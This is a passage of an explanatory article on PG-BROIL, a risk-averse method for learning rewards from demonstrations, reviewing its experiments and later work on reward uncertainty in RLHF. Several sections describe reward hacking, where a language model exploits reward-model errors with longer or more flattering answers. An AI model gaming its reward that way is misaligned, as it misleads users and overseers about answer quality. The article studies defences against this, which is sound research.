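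### Results with demonstrations

Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Behavioral cloning (BC) trains a network to copy the demonstrated actions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's and rewards the policy when that network misclassifies its behavior. Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) adds a CVaR term to GAIL to guard against unlucky episodes, whereas PG-BROIL applies CVaR to reward hypotheses. BC, GAIL, and RAIL cannot use preferences, so they received only the better demonstration from each pair.

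The other two baselines use the same preferences as PG-BROIL. The preference-based reinforcement learning baseline (PBRL) finds the single most likely set of weights, using code from T-REX, a method by Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) that learns one reward function from ranked demonstrations. The Bayesian REX baseline trains on the mean reward function, the same objective PG-BROIL would have with λ = 1. Comparing PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of CVaR.

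| Method | TrashBot: trash collected | TrashBot: gray steps | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target | Boxing: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 | 1.7 ± 5.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 | −0.2 ± 5.8 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 | 0.5 ± 4.9 |
| PBRL | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 | −15.0 ± 8.2 |
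| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 1.6 ± 4.7 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 23.9 ± 13.5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. The TrashBot results cover ten training runs with different random seeds, and the others cover three.

### TrashBot and the white floor

TrashBot drives around a white floor with gray borders and picks up pieces of trash. One of the paper's authors steered it by remote control to produce three pairs of demonstrations. The first pair shows a preference for picking up trash, the second for staying out of the gray, and the third for a demonstration that does better at both. The reward hypotheses assign weights to the features GRAY, WHITE and TRASH.

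The problem comes from WHITE. The person wants clean floors and a robot that stays out of the gray, but such a robot also spends more time on white. Suppose the better demonstration has 3 pieces of trash and 95 white steps and the worse one has 1 piece and 75 white steps (invented numbers). A reward of one per piece of trash puts the better demonstration ahead by 2, while a reward of one per white step puts it ahead by 20. With β = 1, the second reward function explains the preference almost perfectly, so the posterior gives it more weight than the first.

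Tien, He and colleagues (2022) later studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that such distractor features make learned rewards worse, and that training on a wrong reward tends to produce behavior with a high predicted return but a low true return.

In TrashBot, the mean reward function gave WHITE and TRASH roughly equal weights. An episode lasts 100 steps, so a robot that idles on white earns 100 units and one that also collects eight pieces of trash earns 108. Because collecting trash added so little reward, the robot trained with Bayesian REX wandered over the whole white area, and it sometimes picked up too much speed and slid into the gray.

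PBRL's reward weighted trash heavily and gave WHITE only a small positive weight, yet the robot collected 2.6 pieces of trash. Javed and colleagues suggest that training got stuck at a local maximum where the robot mostly stayed on white. If so, PBRL's main problem was the optimization rather than the reward.

Javed and colleagues attribute PG-BROIL's success to hypotheses with a negative weight on WHITE, under which idling on white loses reward. This explanation is incomplete because, given the zero-point problem, a negative WHITE weight doesn't by itself make idling worse than collecting trash. The negative weight does lower the total return under that hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis more likely to fall in the tail.

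In the first run, the WHITE and TRASH weights had a correlation of −0.46 across the 20 hypotheses. Hypotheses that enter the tail because of a low WHITE weight therefore tend to reward trash more, and emphasizing them strengthens the incentive to collect it. This may explain much of the improvement. If so, that part of the improvement depends on where each reward function happens to have its zero, and another task could have the opposite correlation.

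The gray-region result also needs a caveat, because an appendix table gives PG-BROIL 2.04 gray steps and 9.20 pieces of trash after the same 200,000 training steps, against 0.1 gray steps in the main results. The count cannot be negative, so a single run averaging 2.04 would raise a ten-run average to at least 0.2, and the appendix run can hardly be one of the ten behind the main result. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In the same appendix table, GAIL collected 3.32 pieces of trash and spent 0.35 steps in the gray after 16.4 million training steps. PG-BROIL therefore leads in trash collected in both tables, but leads in avoiding the gray region only in the main results.

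### Reacher with a new layout

The second demonstration task reused the arm and the red circle. Javed and colleagues took six demonstrations from different stages of another agent's training and ranked them by their true reward, which gave five preferences. No demonstration entered the circle, and the circle was never near the goal. They then trained and tested the policies in new layouts, where the circle sometimes lay between the arm and the goal.

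The posterior put high probability on reaching the target being good, but the weight on the red region ranged from −1 to +1. The mean and the most likely reward functions both happened to give the region a positive weight, so Bayesian REX and PBRL often entered it. There was no evidence that the weight was positive, because if the prior is symmetric around zero and no demonstration touches the region, the true posterior mean of the weight is zero. The average of 20 independent draws spread evenly between −1 and +1 typically misses zero by about 0.13 in either direction, so with different draws Bayesian REX might have avoided the region.

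PG-BROIL doesn't depend on whether the average reward penalizes the region, because some of the individual hypotheses do. It spent 1.7 steps there, compared with 13.5 for Bayesian REX, and there was no clear difference in time at the target (102.0 against 94.5, with spreads above 60). GAIL and RAIL also stayed out of the region but rarely reached the target.

The test assumes that avoiding the red region is correct. If the region were harmless, PG-BROIL's caution would have had no benefit, though it apparently had little downside here.

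### Boxing

In Atari Boxing, the score is the number of punches landed minus the number received. Javed and colleagues took four episodes from a barely trained agent and ranked them by score. The reward features recorded whether the player hit the opponent, got hit, or stayed away. The mean and most likely reward functions emphasized hitting, so the baselines trained on them stayed close to the opponent and took punches. PG-BROIL also had to do well under reward hypotheses that penalize getting hit, and it scored 23.9, against 1.7 for the next best method.

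In Boxing, caution improved the average true score, whereas the tasks with known probabilities showed a trade-off between CVaR and the mean. These results are compatible because the trade-off concerns the mean over the posterior, which can differ from the true score. The posterior mean in Boxing gave defense too little weight, and optimizing for the worst hypotheses happened to correct that error. The random grids of Bajgar and colleagues had no such systematic error, and optimizing CVaR hardly changed the true return.

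### How much of the tail the experiments used

CVaR is supposed to offer something between the average and the single worst case. With so few hypotheses, it mostly could not:

| Task | Hypotheses | α | Tail contains | Reported λ | Weight on the tail hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 0.95 | worst one | several | varies |
| Pointmass | 5 | 0.96 | worst one | several | varies |
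| Reacher, given probabilities | 3 | 0.9 | worst one | several | varies |
| TrashBot | 20 | 0.95 | worst one | 0.8 | 24% |
| Reacher, demonstrations | 20 | 0.9 | worst two | 0.15 | 86.5% |
| Boxing | 20 | 0.9 | worst two | 0.3 | 73% |

The last column assumes equally likely samples and correctly computed tail weights. In TrashBot, for example, the worst hypothesis gets a weight of 0.24, with 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 from the mean term and 0.2 from the tail term. The other 19 hypotheses get 0.04 each.

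In four of the six tasks, replacing CVaR with the minimum over the hypotheses would leave the objective unchanged, so the experiments mostly test a blend of average and worst case. They provide good evidence that such a blend can help, but little evidence about whether CVaR is the right way to measure the tail.

A list of 20 sampled reward functions can also omit an important one, and PG-BROIL cannot hedge against a reward function that isn't on its list. If a disastrous reward function has a posterior probability of 5%, 20 independent draws have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of all missing it. With so few features, using more samples would take little extra computation, so the small sample is a weakness of the experiments more than of the algorithm.

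Choosing λ is harder. Javed and colleagues report the best value they found for TrashBot and Boxing, judged by the trash collected, the time in the gray and the game score. Someone who could measure success that directly would have little need to infer a reward from demonstrations. The reported values, 0.8, 0.15 and 0.3, also show no pattern that would help a user choose λ for a new task. Picking the best of several settings gives PG-BROIL some advantage over the baselines, but the gaps in TrashBot and Boxing look too large for that alone to explain.

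The preferences were also unusually clean. A person supplied them only in TrashBot, while in the other two tasks a program ranked the demonstrations by the true reward or score. The hand-made features helped too, because someone had already decided that getting hit or entering the red region might matter. If a relevant feature is missing, no reward hypothesis includes it, so no value of λ or α will make the policy cautious about it.

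## Safe imitation learning and uncertain reward models since 2021

Javed and colleagues present PG-BROIL as a method for safe policy optimization. Here, "safe" means only that the finished policy should not, on average over episodes, perform terribly under the reward functions that are plausible given the posterior. This doesn't cover accidents during training, when the robot tries out actions freely. Other researchers have pursued safe imitation learning by having the robot ask a person for help or by calculating how badly a policy could perform.

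### Asking, bounding and hedging

A robot that only copies demonstrated actions tends to drift, because a small mistake takes it to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it makes a larger one. DAgger, from 2011, addresses this by letting the robot act, having a person supply the right action for each state it reached, and retraining. Safe variants hand control to the person when the robot is unsure. Two variants from 2021 try to interrupt the person less often. LazyDAgger reduces how often control switches back and forth, and ThriftyDAgger keeps its requests for help within a set limit and makes them in states that look unfamiliar or risky. Javed and colleagues object that safe variants of DAgger become robust only by converging to the demonstrator's own policy and always need an expert at hand.

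In 2018, Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum, who later worked on BROIL, published a method that uses the posterior over reward functions to bound a finished policy's possible loss. It might show, for example, that with 95% probability the policy falls short of the best one by no more than 3 units. As Brown and colleagues explain, this method evaluates a policy through its value at risk but does not optimize one. PG-BROIL, by contrast, hedges against reward uncertainty during training, without a person present, but doesn't produce a bound.

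*Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) divides the research of Brown's lab into work on maintaining uncertainty about what a person wants, making behavior robust to that uncertainty, and asking for more input to reduce it. A robot could combine these approaches by inferring a posterior over reward functions, training a policy with PG-BROIL, bounding the policy's loss, and asking the person a question if the bound is too loose.

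The robot in the corner, from the first section, shows what a question can add. Its shortcut over the red tiles beats the detour unless red is ruinous, which has a probability of 0.05. If the robot can ask about red and gets a truthful answer, it takes the shortcut except in that case:

| Plan | Mean | CVaR (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 6.1 | −23 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then choose | 8.7 | 3 |

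Asking does better on both measures, as long as the penalty for asking isn't too large. Under BROIL's objective, the answer is worth 1 unit at λ = 0 and 2.6 units at λ = 1. Its value peaks at about 5.9 units near λ = 0.86, where the shortcut and the detour are tied. Hedging is least satisfactory there because the robot must give up either a good average or a tolerable worst case.

Brown reports progress on several parts of this program, including a method that lets a system determine with high confidence whether it has seen enough demonstrations of a task. The lab also developed a strategy that lets one person supervise a fleet of robots, and extended it to surgical retraction, in which a robot holds tissue out of the way. In the slides for a related talk, *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, Brown adds the goal of "unit tests" that check whether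 a learned reward or policy matches what a person wants.

### When the harmful feature is missing

Hedging and bounding both depend on the posterior containing a reward function close to the true one. Suppose a power cable lies across TrashBot's white floor, and driving over it carries a true reward of −50. None of the robot's three reward features represents the cable. On one route, the robot crosses the cable and collects 8 pieces of trash. On another, it goes around the cable and collects 7, with the same number of white steps.

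Under every hypothesis that rewards trash, the route over the cable is better by the value of one piece of trash. If all the hypotheses reward trash, this route has the higher mean and the higher CVaR for any α. A bound computed from the same hypotheses would show no loss from choosing it over the other route. A robot that asks for help only when its reward hypotheses disagree about what to do would not ask. A check for unfamiliar camera images might still detect the cable, because it does not rely on the reward features.

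More feedback can make the problem worse. Suppose a person compares the two routes ten times and always prefers the one around the cable, and the only difference the robot records is that this route picks up one less piece of trash. In Bayesian REX's preference model with β = 1, each judgment is about 2.7 times as probable if a piece of trash is worth −1 as if it is worth +1. After ten judgments the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. The robot becomes nearly certain that the person dislikes having trash picked up, which leaves almost no uncertainty for CVaR to hedge against.

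The NeurIPS referees of Brown and colleagues' paper raised the general problem in 2020. One wrote that "the key issue is how to handle misspecification of the Bayesian prior". Another asked for theoretical or empirical evidence of how the method performs when the reward distribution is wrong, and a third asked how sampling errors would affect the optimization. The published paper has no experiment on misspecification and only one sentence about it, which refers readers without a good prior to existing techniques from robust Bayesian analysis. Brown and colleagues do state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, and add that financial systems still crash occasionally despite using risk-sensitive measures. The 2021 experiments, which used hand-picked features, did not settle the question of misspecification either.

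CVaR partly addresses the objection. It can raise a hypothesis's weight to 1/(1 − α) times its probability, so at α = 0.95 it allows for a posterior that understates the probability of a bad hypothesis by a factor of up to 20. But a hypothesis about cables has probability zero in the example, so CVaR gives it no weight.

### Reward models for chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains language models on a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. RLHF usually uses the same preference formula as Bayesian REX, but with a network's score in place of a weighted sum of features.

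The data used to train reward models are noisy. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), trained experts and outside annotators judged the same 209 pairs of answers, and the two groups agreed on only 70% of them. A language model can also exploit the reward model's errors, a problem known as reward hacking. For example, it may write longer or more flattering answers that score well without being better.

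One remedy is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early work. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared combining the scores of such an ensemble by their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The last two rules, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year, but noted that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way.

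All three rules pass on in full any error that the reward models share. If every model scores a long answer 3 points too high, the mean and the minimum both rise by 3 and the variance stays the same. As with the cable, the ensemble is wrong about the long answer even though its members agree. Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same comparisons or start from the same pretrained network.

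### Reward-Robust RLHF

Yan and colleagues went on to propose an objective that looks much like BROIL's:

J_λ = λ J_perform + (1 − λ) J_robust

The reward model is one network with five output heads, each trained on a random fifth of the data. Each head gives an average score and a standard deviation for every answer. J_perform uses the score from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and J_robust uses the score from the lowest-scoring head. Both include the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

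BROIL instead takes a probability-weighted average over all hypotheses, and uses CVaR where Yan and colleagues use the minimum. With five equally likely heads, CVaR equals the minimum for any α of 0.8 or more, because it then depends only on the worst head. Yan and colleagues credit the idea to a 2006 paper by Xu and Mannor on decision processes with uncertain rewards and do not cite BROIL, so the two objectives were developed in parallel.

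They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for 800 steps at six values of λ and tested it on 16 benchmarks. They report accuracy gains over ordinary RLHF (λ = 1) of 2.42% for λ = 0.4 and 2.03% for λ = 0.6. Their detailed results show that these are relative gains, measured against the starting model's scores. In percentage points, the gains are about half as large. These are the averages over the 15 benchmarks that measure accuracy, leaving out an emotional-intelligence test with a different scale:

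| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain over λ = 1 (percentage points) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Every cautious setting did better than ordinary RLHF, but the best blend scored only 0.06 points higher than the pure worst case (λ = 0), and the tables have no error bars. About 30% of the total gain at λ = 0.4 came from a single benchmark of school mathematics problems, where ordinary RLHF lowered the model's accuracy from 33.2% to 31.5%, while the λ = 0.4 version reached 36.2%. Most of the benchmarks are exam-style tests, which measure reward hacking only indirectly.

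In a separate comparison, training on the lowest of the five scores worked better than training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Yan and colleagues suggest that underrating a good answer does little harm because a question usually has other good answers, whereas overrating a bad one can misdirect training. They acknowledge that the method cannot fully prevent reward hacking when all heads make similar errors, which is a real concern because the heads share most of one network.

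### One worst case per answer or one per policy

The formula for J_robust averages the scores over all answers and then takes the minimum across reward heads, but judging from the description of the experiments, the code appears to take the minimum separately for each answer. The difference can be large. Suppose one head scores two answers 1 and 0, another scores them 0 and 1, and the policy gives each answer half the time. Taking the minimum for each answer first gives 0 for both, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each head, so the minimum is 0.5.

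PG-BROIL uses the per-policy version, which suits its premise that the person has one true reward function unknown to the robot. This version also lets the policy spread its risk. Always giving the same answer would have a worst case of 0, while alternating between answers has a worst case of 0.5. The per-answer version is more pessimistic because it allows a different reward model to be right for each answer.

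A per-policy worst case can, however, miss a single dangerous answer. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers. Model A scores 999 of them at 1 and one dangerous answer at −100, for an average of about 0.90. Model B scores every answer at 0.8. B is the worst model for the policy as a whole, so A's low score for the dangerous answer has no effect. Taking the minimum score for each answer would preserve the −100. This method is also easier to add to existing training software because it changes only the score of each answer, whereas PG-BROIL must identify the hypotheses in the tail after every batch.

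Either version requires scores that are comparable across models, so PG-BROIL's zero-point problem arises again. When Yan and colleagues scored one dataset with five separately trained reward models, the models' average scores ranged from −0.98 to 6.70. Taking the minimum of the raw scores would mostly pick whichever model gives low numbers. They proposed subtracting each model's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but did not train a language model this way because of the computation required.

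In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) apply the per-answer approach without a separate reward model. They treat an answer's reward as more uncertain when fewer comparisons connect it to other answers. They subtract this uncertainty from the reward and show that doing so lowers the answer's probability by an exponential factor. In a small gridworld with safe and risky actions, their method earned 0.609, against 0.570 for the standard method, with 73% fewer constraint violations. Their language-model test is much weaker evidence. A simplified version of the method left a small model's accuracy at predicting preferences unchanged at 58%, with a confidence interval of roughly 48% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

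### A formula that joins the ensemble rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all related. They start with a probability distribution over the score r of a single answer and imagine an adversary who can shift it towards low scores. The adversary pays for each shift in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The answer's score after the best such attack is

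−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is the entropic risk measure that Javed and colleagues tried in PG-BROIL, with 1/β in place of η. Hahami and colleagues apply it to each answer instead of the whole policy. A larger β penalizes the attack more heavily. When β is very large, the adversary can barely change anything and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with 1/(2β) as the coefficient.

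For other distributions, the variance penalty is only an approximation. Suppose that eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2 (invented numbers):

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty rates the answer far below the lowest score any model gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few models provide too little data to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. For distributions with extreme outliers, they suggest CVaR.

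The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains the best language model. The formula also has the same limitation as the rules it unites. Adding 3 points to every model's score raises the result by exactly 3, and the adversary can't shift probability to a score that has zero probability in the original distribution.

### Robustness without a list of hypotheses

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one, and a reference policy whose behavior is acceptable, instead of a list of reward functions. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation ρ in the situations the reference policy encounters. The true reward can be any function that satisfies this condition, including one that depends on features nobody specified.

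They then derive the worst case over all such functions. With the rewards rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, a new policy's improvement in true reward is at least

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − m²)

where m is the new policy's average proxy reward and D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies behave. The first term credits the proxy score in proportion to how far one can trust it, and the second charges for leaving familiar territory. Take a policy with m = 2 and D = 9. If ρ = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.8. If ρ = 0.4, the formula gives −1.2, so the same policy could be worse than the reference despite its high proxy score.

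This would help with the power cable. If the reference policy never drives over cables, D is infinite for any policy that does, even if the robot has no feature for cables. However, the method also discourages unfamiliar behavior that would be harmless or better.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic response, glucose management, a tomato-watering gridworld and a language-model task. They compared it mainly with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalizes departures from a reference policy. They also trained a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is closer to the reward hypotheses in PG-BROIL. Both versions had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. As with BROIL, the worst-case comparison favors the new method because it optimizes worst-case return.

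Liu and colleagues also ran a test close to what the 2020 referees wanted, although for a different algorithm. They evaluated the policies against worst-case rewards that could use features absent from the proxy, such as the political cost in the pandemic task's true reward. The general version's performance barely changed, while the version that relied on a list of known features got worse. In the language-model task, they also tried a reward model ensemble. It improved only slightly on the reference policy's true return and had a lower worst-case return than their method, though the "true" reward there was itself a larger reward model.

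The guarantee is weaker in practice because the program has to estimate D with a neural network. That network had too little training in the original ORPO, so the policies still entered situations that the reference policy never visited. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network for longer, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks they could not rule out that it was missing rare events. When a policy entered unvisited situations, they left those episodes out of the worst-case scores and separately reported how often they occurred. The correlation ρ is also unknown in a real application. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but a good score under an assumed correlation doesn't show that the assumption is true.
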